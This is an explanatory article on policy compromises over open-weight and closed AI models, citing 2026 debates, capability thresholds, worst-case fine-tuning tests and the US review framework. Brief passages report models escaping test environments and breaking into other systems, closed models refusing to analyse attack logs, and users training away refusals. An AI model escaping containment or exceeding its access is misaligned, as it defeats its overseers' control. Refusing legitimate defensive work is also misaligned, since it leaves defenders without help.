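# Compromises between centralized and decentralized control of advanced AI

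## What does each camp fear, and what would a real compromise have to do?

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many compromises over who should control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They all aim to reduce both the risk that very capable AI systems will cause or enable a catastrophe and the risk that whoever controls those systems will gain power nobody else can check. The proposals include licences for developers, delays before publishing a model, outside inspection, emergency powers that expire, and public money for defence.

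Any compromise has to win over two camps. The centralizing camp wants to reduce the risk from AI by limiting who may build, hold or release the most capable models, while the decentralizing camp wants to reduce it by keeping models, knowledge and decisions spread among many parties. Both camps are informal, and many people agree with one on some questions and with the other on others.

### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

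Much of the dispute is about how developers distribute their models. An AI model consists largely of its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

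Developers can grant several levels of access to a model. They can keep it inside the company, or run it on the company's servers and let customers use it through an app or from their own programs. Some companies also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. Bengio and colleagues call such models "open-weight" rather than "open source" because most developers who publish weights don't publish the training data or training code.

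A company that runs a closed model can filter its answers, enforce rules of use and, as the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out, control every point of access. It loses these controls when it publishes the model, because other people can then run it on their own machines without sending requests through the company's. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists several things the developer can no longer do, including see who uses the model, spot patterns of abuse, trace a harmful act to its source, and keep in place the hidden marks that identify AI-generated text and images. Users can also train away a model's refusals, and once one person shares the altered version, everyone else can download it.

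The developer also can't recall an open model after releasing it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file still has it. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can correct it for all customers at once, while the publisher of an open model can only offer a corrected version and hope people adopt it.

The largest open models need substantial computing hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Closed weights are also risky because thieves could copy them and strip out the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

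### The fear of catastrophe

The centralizing camp's most concrete fear is misuse that kills on a large scale. In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, Dario Amodei, the American developer's chief executive, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a virus of pandemic strength, while a defence would take years to organise even if all went well. If so, giving attackers and defenders the same model would still leave attackers with an advantage. Amodei treats this as an open empirical question and wants developers to test for it before release. He regards the threat to computer security as already established, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he cites Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

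The other catastrophe, loss of control, needs no malicious user. An AI system pursues ends its makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop it. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, explained the standard argument for centralization, which is that a single controller can press a kill switch if the time comes. Having fewer rivals also reduces the pressure on each to take risks for fear that another will win. People inside the industry share the worry. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary.

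Open weights make misuse harder to prevent, but their effect on loss of control is less clear. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. However, one of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, publishes open models and so has a stake in that conclusion, and a lack of evidence about an event that has not happened yet is weak reassurance. Open release does remove the kill switch, but a model can also escape control inside a closed laboratory, where nobody outside is watching.

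*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. If companies keep unreleased models in-house, outsiders cannot misuse them. But the companies may still lose control of the models, and only the company that holds a model can examine its abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a research aim secure ways for outside authorities to learn of internal uses of AI that cross regulatory thresholds.

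### The fear of unchecked power

The decentralizing camp mainly fears that a single firm or government will have sole control of such a model. It expects safety rules to make that outcome more likely, partly through regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. A version of this argument published in 2024 by Chatham House, a policy institute in London, holds that licensing could concentrate development in a few major companies, that the companies calling for closed models on safety grounds are often the same ones, and that concentrated power is itself a fundamental risk of AI.

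Throughout the debate, people suspect each other's motives. When Anthropic stayed out of an industry letter defending open weights in July 2026, the investor Bill Gurley attributed its reluctance to commercial strategy, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The signatories could face the same charge, since they include chip makers and cloud companies that gain when more customers run their own models. A policy that enriches its advocates can still be right, but the suspicion matters because a regulator that takes its advice from the leading laboratories will not reassure people who distrust those laboratories.

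Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also makes a safety argument. It says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that when a society relies on only a few of them, each is a single point of failure. It concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

Surveillance is the clearest present-day example of this fear. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities let a protest take place, identify the participants afterwards with cameras and facial recognition, and come to their doors days or months later. Amodei describes how this could go further, with AI inferring the private details of every citizen's life from data already on sale, and automated weapons carrying out unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. Buterin adds that distrust of central control extends well beyond American libertarians.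 Some people might accept their own government as the world's sole holder of powerful AI, but far fewer would accept a major government picked at random.

Both camps can cite a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented.

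This can reassure people who fear dangerous models, because a withdrawal on that scale is possible only while the weights stay closed. It can also worry people who fear unchecked power, since one government took a tool away from users worldwide without explanation. Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the order had deprived defenders of the best models. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu AI launched its GLM-5.2 model and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American models.

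### People who hold both fears

Buterin and Amodei each hold both fears. In the 2024 interview, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9 percent, and he called an inescapable AI-armed world government a deeply scary prospect. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay named after his programme for speeding up defensive technology that also spreads power, he warns both camps. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects either catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who keeps power permanently. He also argues that the centre is often the source of the risk. Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". In his July statement, he ranked authoritarian states with superior AI as his primary concern, ahead of misuse and badly aligned models.

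The two men nonetheless favour different policies. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to share advanced chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Buterin objects that export controls require trusting one's own side, and would rather any limits applied equally to everyone. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suspects that much of the dispute comes from differing trust in authority, even when people argue about the technical question of whether AI will go rogue. Wiblin grew up in Australia under institutions he could broadly trust, while Buterin comes from Russia. This is conjecture, without survey data to support it, but it would explain why people who accept the same two dangers can rank them differently and disagree over proposals.

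Buterin also sees that a world of many competing AIs could collapse into the concentration its supporters want to avoid. If several developers' AI systems all improve exponentially at the same rate, a developer whose system is 20 percent more capable than its rival's keeps that 20 percent lead, and the balance of power survives. But if more capable systems also improve faster, the lead keeps growing, and a single large discovery could give all the power to whoever makes it first.

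Centralization has a comparable weakness. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from the safety rules they pass. Control could therefore be strictest for the parties that pose less danger.

### Four questions for a compromise

Neither camp can prove its forecast, so a compromise has to work for people who still disagree about which danger is greater. Four questions help test whether a proposal can do that.

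A real compromise has to work in the situations each camp fears most. The centralizing camp most fears a model that lets a small group kill millions, or one that its makers cannot stop. The decentralizing camp most fears a government or company whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's and whose orders nobody can refuse. A safety law with a military exemption could work well for years and still not help in either situation.

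*Who can trigger, change or end it?* The June order came from the executive branch alone. Amodei's proposal for US law would also let the government block a model, but only based on a third party's assessment and only for four kinds of risk: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that accelerates the other three. He adds that the law must guard against political favouritism, but his essay leaves open how it would do so. For anyone who distrusts the government of the day, whether the proposal is acceptable depends on how that protection is designed.

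*What happens if one camp's forecast proves wrong?* The signatories of the July letter expect open models to strengthen defenders, while Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will gain more. The balance may differ between software, where defenders can patch a flaw, and biology, where they may need years to produce and distribute a vaccine. If governments trust the signatories and they are wrong, dangerous weights will stay in circulation permanently. Wrongly trusting Amodei would slow research, raise prices for customers, and give a few companies a lead that safety didn't require. People who design a compromise should be able to say what harm each mistake would do and who would bear it.

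*Can the side that loses still reverse the result?* Either side's loss may be permanent. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are in circulation, whereas a developer can open a closed model later. This difference seems to favour caution about release, but it assumes that someone will be able to make the holder share the model or submit to outside control. A government that has used AI to crush its opposition will not give up that advantage on request, and neither will a company that has become too powerful for its regulator to control.

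### A rule that both camps could sign

A law that let anyone publish the weights of weak models without permission, but did not cover strong ones, would attract support easily, since weak models worry almost nobody. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Buterin has discussed a related exemption from AI regulation for models that run on ordinary consumer hardware. He reasons that the practical benefits of open models, such as privacy and freedom from a supplier's sudden changes, apply only to models small enough for people to run themselves. He expected the exemption to win over some opponents of regulation, but far from all.

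If a developer builds a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, this law allows it to publish the weights immediately, which is what the centralizing camp fears. The developer can also keep the model for itself or give it to a single security service, which is what the decentralizing camp fears. In either case, no official or outside body has the legal power to intervene.

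Even the agreed exemption for weak models could fail if "weak" means "able to run on a laptop". Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so the exemption would in time cover models that alarmed people when they were new. The losing side could not undo the result, because nobody could recall the published weights, and a company or government that had pulled ahead in secret would have no legal duty to disclose its model, share it or submit it to inspection.

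## How much do the camps already agree on?

People from both camps had accepted free release of most open models well before 2026. In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, brought researchers, company staff and former officials to Bellagio, Italy, for several days of talks. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) then listed seven points on which its eighteen authors agreed and seventeen questions they left open. They included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Others came from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, from the open-model research group EleutherAI, and from universities. One, Janet Napolitano, had been US secretary of homeland security. Nobody from OpenAI or a Chinese developer signed. The signatories stressed that the seven points committed neither them nor their employers to any action.

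They agreed that open and closed models both have a legitimate place and will continue to coexist. They knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had published an open model it clearly should have kept closed, though they called this judgement tentative because nobody yet knew how to measure a model's overall effect. They also accepted that a few existing models, and an unknown number of future ones, might be too dangerous to publish immediately. For those they recommended "precautionary friction", such as starting with a few users and widening access gradually. They thought developers should weigh the added benefit of a release against its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. They also thought developers should test more capable models more thoroughly and explain their release decisions publicly.

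The participants at Bellagio left open the questions that decide individual cases. They did not settle whether a danger threshold should be a number, such as the amount of computation used in training, or a description in words. They also did not settle how far governments should test models themselves. Governments know things about national security that companies don't, but companies may gain too much influence over them, and politicians may interfere with the results. Participants also disagreed about how much better tests would help. Some hoped that tests would show how close a model was to the threshold, while others expected people to keep disputing where the threshold should be. Everyone could therefore support restricting dangerous models without specifying which models were dangerous.

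### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download for free. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) described it as rivalling the best American models. But a joint evaluation by the British and American governments found it significantly less capable at cyberattacks than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

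US officials had considered restricting Chinese open models the year before. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), their ideas included putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have cut off American users who lacked a licence, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped these plans, but some of them had left by the time K3 appeared, and the idea of a ban regained support.

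On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, create competition at every level of the industry, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also say openness can make AI safer, because many outside researchers can examine a model and fix its flaws. They want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

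Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Amazon and SpaceX signed too, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, though Anthropic still wasn't one of them.

Signing the letter did not necessarily mean opposing regulation. Shortly before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published a framework for federal governance of AI, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Forlini suspects that OpenAI also disliked the idea of a government dictating which models companies may offer, weeks after the order that took Anthropic's models off the market.

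Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposed a ban because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Stopping those businesses from using Chinese models, he argued, would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers. He added that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services, which a rule about open weights would not cover.

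He also asked for powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to be kept out of China, and for action against industrial-scale distillation, the mass use of one model's outputs to train another. He called for mandatory safety testing of all "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed, before release.

### The two texts side by side

| Question | The July letter | Amodei's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US ban open weights? | No | No |
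| Do open weights widen access, competition and customer control? | Yes | Yes, with competition growing "at least for some use cases" |
| Can a developer take back published weights? | No | No |
| Does openness make AI safer? | It may be one of the most important paths to safety | Not necessarily; tests should decide |
| Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | The opposite is at least as likely |
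| What should the law do about distillation? | Target unlawful copying and leave the technique alone | Target industrial-scale operations |
| Should the law require tests before release? | No position | Yes, for "sufficiently capable" models |
| Should the US block chip sales to China? | No position | Yes |
| Should the government expand computing for startups and researchers? | Yes | No position |
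| Is it dangerous to rely on a few closed models? | Yes | No position |

Amodei and the signatories both call for targeted measures on distillation, which Amodei presents as a point of agreement, but their aims differ. The signatories object to unlawful copying and defend distillation in general as a normal way of learning from other people's work. Amodei objects to distillation because it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. A law against unlawful copying would not cover the same cases as a law meant to keep China behind.

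They explicitly disagree about whether openness makes AI safer. The signatories point to open-source software, where public code has let many people find and fix flaws. Bateman and colleagues had already noted in 2024, however, that people cannot yet analyse an AI model as fully as ordinary code, even with access to its weights. A recent incident supports the signatories. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Closed commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models instead, Axios reported. But this is only one case, and it concerns computer security, while Amodei's main example is biology.

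Each text also fails to address the other side's strongest concern. Amodei lists which parts of the letter he accepts and rejects, but he doesn't respond to its warning about relying on a few closed models. His testing rule would apply to closed models, but testing a model for dangerous abilities doesn't limit the power of the company that owns it.

The signatories take no position on mandatory testing. They praise evaluation as something that openness makes possible, and they favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That phrase could allow a rule based on laboratory tests, or it could mean that somebody has to suffer the harm first. Google, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI all signed the letter. All five also had staff or fellows who helped write the 2024 paper, which favoured some precautionary hurdles before developers publish the weights of many frontier models,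 but the letter does not propose any.

### Would testing amount to a ban?

Mike Masnick, writing on the technology blog Techdirt (2026), thinks Amodei rejects a ban while asking for measures that would cripple good open models. He grants that safety testing matters and that Amodei's rule would cover Anthropic's own models. But he expects that a legal mandate would turn testing into box-checking that only the largest companies could afford, bringing back a market with just a few providers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) found Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

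Masnick objects even more strongly to the crackdown on distillation. He argues that tests would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, so a separate rule on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. This holds for misuse by criminals, but it doesn't address Amodei's greater fear, that an authoritarian state will overtake the US. Such a state could train a model on copied outputs, keep it for its own army and never submit it to an American test. But a crackdown adopted for that reason would still shield American companies from cheaper rivals.

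In his statement, Amodei partly answers the charge about cost by citing industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. That exemption would spare most small developers, but it wouldn't help companies that publish open models close to the frontier. Those models are the most likely to give customers an alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI.

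Open developers may have more to fear from a test's result than from its price. If a test showed that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks, a closed developer could tighten its access controls and perhaps release the model anyway. An open developer would have no such controls. The same result could therefore allow one company to sell a model and stop another from publishing an equally capable one. Amodei hopes better training methods will narrow the gap, and cites research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. He wants tests to determine whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it, but he doesn't specify in his statement what should happen to a model that fails.

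Scott Alexander considers the statement ambiguous for a related reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he notes that Amodei praises only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that forecast is right, Amodei's praise will soon not apply to the strongest open models.

Alexander also shows that opposing a ban may reveal little about someone's longer-term view. He belongs to the loose community that worries about catastrophe from AI, and he reports that most of its organisations have stayed neutral on open weights. He is also neutral and sees no point in campaigning for a ban now, partly because he expects governments to impose one after the first serious AI-assisted attack. He would be glad but surprised if defenders proved him wrong.

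### Agreement without a definition

Both sides can support testing in general while expecting different thresholds for "sufficiently capable", as Kimi K3 illustrates. If a regulator set the threshold just above K3's abilities, the signatories could accept mandatory testing with little immediate disruption, since the open models they use today would be exempt. But Amodei's rule would then not affect open models until a stronger one was released. A threshold below K3 would cover a model that American companies already want to use, and many signatories would probably regard the rule as one of the "premature restrictions" they oppose.

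The White House ran into the same difficulty in August, when it completed a voluntary framework for reviewing models for up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. It excluded open models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open models. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check which models it covered.

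Companies that favour testing also differ over how strict it should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a state bill that required independent tests every six months, public reports on the findings, and penalties for companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements, Axios reported.

The agreement against banning open weights as a category is more substantial. It excludes a policy that officials had seriously considered, and it does not depend on setting a threshold. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that as of mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight companies on the Entity List over distillation, although it was restricting the models in other ways, including bans on government purchases. Both sides also accept that published weights cannot be recalled, which is a reason to test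 a model before release even for someone who expects most models to pass. And both would support legal action against plainly unlawful copying.

The camps also agree that harmless open models should circulate freely, but this agreement is much weaker because it will last only until a regulator has to decide whether a particular model is harmless.

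## Should a model's openness depend on what it can do?

The drafters of a capability rule try to decide which open models count as harmless before any particular model is in dispute. They first choose a danger, such as a model that can help someone without scientific training make a dangerous virus. They then set a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which stricter rules begin. The threshold could be a score on a set of laboratory problems, or a trial in which novices using the model succeed at tasks that novices with only a search engine fail. The developer or an outside body tests each new model before release. The developer may publish the weights if the model falls below the threshold, but otherwise must withhold them or widen access in stages.

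The drafters have to choose an exact threshold, although models' abilities increase gradually. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares this to a speed limit, which governments set even though choosing 65 miles an hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary. The comparison shows why a crude threshold can be acceptable. But a developer cannot withdraw a published model the way a speeding driver can slow down, so a cautious drafter would set the threshold some way below the level that seems dangerous.

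### Testing the model an attacker would have

A company that runs a closed model can test it with the refusals and filters its customers will encounter. Testers learn little from the same test of an open model, because users can train the refusals away, sometimes in minutes (MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while training it for ordinary purposes, and standard tests often missed the change. Testers of an open model therefore need to measure what it can do after someone has deliberately trained it to cause harm.

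OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss-120b, a model with 117 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they had it practise on "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

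The modified model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but the researchers judged that it did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This was a demanding test, since few attackers have training tools as good as OpenAI's. But OpenAI also chose the danger level, ran the tests and had a model it wanted to release. The result also applies only to the methods of 2025, and anyone who downloaded the weights then can now combine them with better software or training data.

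### Can developers build safety into the weights?

A developer whose model is too dangerous to publish could try to remove the dangerous ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested one way to do this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then attacked the models by training them on the missing material.

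The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (word fragments). Safeguards added after a model's main training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

Filtering could therefore let a developer publish a model that would otherwise fail a biology test, provided that testers also give the model search tools. It seems harder to apply to hacking, because finding and exploiting software flaws takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing software. A developer who filtered out those skills could ruin the model for programmers. The experiment also used small models, and a frontier model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

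Özcan and colleagues describe other possible safeguards, including training a model to resist tampering, encrypting its parameters, and "unlearning", which tries to erase selected knowledge from a finished model. They consider all of these early-stage. For now, a regulator would have little reason to accept such a safeguard without seeing it survive an attack.

### Compared with what?

A capability test measures what a model can do, but people may already be able to get some of the same help elsewhere. The participants at Bellagio therefore wanted developers to weigh marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what is already available. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, took the same approach in CDT (2024), comparing open models with closed ones and with older technologies such as the internet.

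MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus in a laboratory, adding that he wanted to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The test showed that the model no longer refused. To estimate the marginal risk, a tester would also need to know whether the instructions were correct, and how much further a novice could get with them than with published papers and a search engine.

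Judging models by their marginal risk protects open developers from being blamed for information anyone can find. But every release raises the baseline for the next one. If one company publishes a dangerous model, its competitors can truthfully say that another model of the same strength adds little risk. Özcan and colleagues describe how this could happen. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open R1 model scored higher than Opus 4 on combined tests of general ability. Those scores don't establish that R1 was equally useful for making weapons, but the example shows how a cautious company's decision can lose its effect when another company publishes.

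A workable rule would therefore use both measures. Low marginal risk could justify publishing a model that has some worrying skills, while a fixed ceiling would stop small increases in risk from adding up to a large one.

### Measuring computation instead

Capability tests need a finished model and people who know how to test it. A compute threshold is simpler, because it applies stricter rules once training has used more than a set amount of computation. Engineers commonly estimate the computation, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

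C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Doubling the number of tokens doubles this to about 1.2 × 10²⁵. Developers can calculate this before training starts, so they and the regulator know in advance which rules will apply.

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold between those two figures. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU market. Below the threshold, the Act exempts qualifying free and open-source models from some paperwork, including detailed technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training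 data.

Above the line, open developers lose that exemption. Like closed developers, they have to test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The amount of computation creates only a presumption, which evidence about the model can override. A developer above the line can argue that its model is exceptionally harmless, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the line based on evidence such as test results and the number of users.

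Computation is a poor measure of danger by itself. Better training methods can produce more capable models with the same amount of computation, and distillation can transfer some of a large model's skill to a much smaller one. A large model trained mostly on poetry could also exceed a computation threshold without being very capable in biology. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others on the list. They still regard size as a useful rough guide to capability, and a regulator could use it to exempt most small developers without testing their models.

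The Act applies the same systemic-risk duties to open and closed models, but some of its powers work only on closed ones. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers will struggle to monitor open models after release, and encourages them to focus on safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

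### Access between open and closed

With a single cutoff, a model is either released to everyone or withheld from everyone. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose several levels of access. Most models would remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data under security rules.

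The next level is a sandbox, a controlled computing environment where researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

The two restricted levels, downloads for vetted researchers and access through a sandbox, carry different risks. One researcher who leaks a downloaded model can make it permanently available to everyone, so vetting has to work every time. A sandbox prevents such a leak as long as it stays secure, but its operator can watch what researchers do, limit their experiments or shut them out. A scientist investigating the company that runs the sandbox would therefore have good reason to prefer a download.

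Özcan and colleagues also leave the hardest decision, where to set the thresholds, to others. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons, and they don't propose a score that would move a model from one level to the next. They ask developers for credible evidence that release is safe, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. The centralizing camp would welcome that, but many open developers would object, since nobody can fully prove that a model will never help an attacker.

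### The American exemption

The US government adopted part of a capability rule in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or publishing AI models.

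The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. The August framework introduced the exemption for American open models, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, The Wall Street Journal). Industry executives have said that skipping even a voluntary review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

The exemption reverses the logic of the compromise. Suppose two companies build models with equal hacking ability, and one sells access while the other plans to publish the weights. The government asks to test only the first model, even though its developer keeps control of it. A company could even avoid review by publishing its model's weights, a step nobody can undo.

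MacCarthy uses two versions of Meta's Muse Spark model as an example. In August, Meta disclosed that version 1.1, a closed model, had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, after an outside testing firm made a configuration error. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this plan is no reason to test 1.2 less rigorously. The framework's definition might not have covered either version, since Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to take part. But if it covered both, the exemption would apply only to 1.2, the version Meta planned to publish.

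The exemption's defenders have several arguments. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. Fortune (2026) reported that fewer obstacles could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. The exemption also fits existing policy, since the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) promised to encourage open models.

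If open models are weaker, however, a capability threshold would already exempt them. A separate exemption for open models matters only when one reaches the threshold, which is when supporters of centralized control most want it tested. Helping smaller companies catch up is a better reason to exempt weak models than strong ones, because a company whose model has reached the frontier no longer needs that help.

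Another defence is that a voluntary American framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, as the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He has a point, since a Chinese company has little reason to volunteer for review by the US government. But this doesn't explain why the framework exempts American companies' open models.

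Some opponents of testing call it pointless because attackers will strip out the safeguards anyway. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, by distilling the models or training them further. Worst-case testing is a stronger reply, because testers remove the safeguards first and then measure what the model can do. If the stripped model is too weak to help an attacker, the developer can publish it even though its refusals won't last.

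凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by WIRED, says that officials' plan to include open models in AI regulation would apply once a model matched Anthropic's Mythos class or OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials feared a double standard in which businesses avoided cheaper open models because only closed ones had government approval. Exemption could therefore put open developers at a commercial disadvantage. The officials also recognised that tests lasting up to 30 days could hold back development.

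The proposed change would bring the framework closer to a capability rule, but outsiders can't check how it would work because the text was still secret on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), and a coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the text. The big closed developers thus knew more about the rules than the companies the proposed change would affect.

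*The open weight paradox* describes an earlier American rule under which the Commerce Department controlled exports of some closed model weights but exempted published ones, because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". The department moved to withdraw the rule in May 2025. Because the exemption depended on the current balance of benefits and risks, the same reasoning could support testing open models once they become more dangerous.

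### Are weights speech?

Even if Congress passed a mandatory rule, American courts might strike it down. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before it is published. If weights count as speech, a law requiring developers to get permission before publishing them would look like prior restraint.

Supporters of this objection point to cases where courts treated computer code as expression. An article in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", because developers build them from human expression. A restriction would then have to survive strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires it to serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly drawn. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, bases a related argument on the outputs of AI models. He says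 Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that a company's choices about training data and guardrails deserve the same protection as an editor's.

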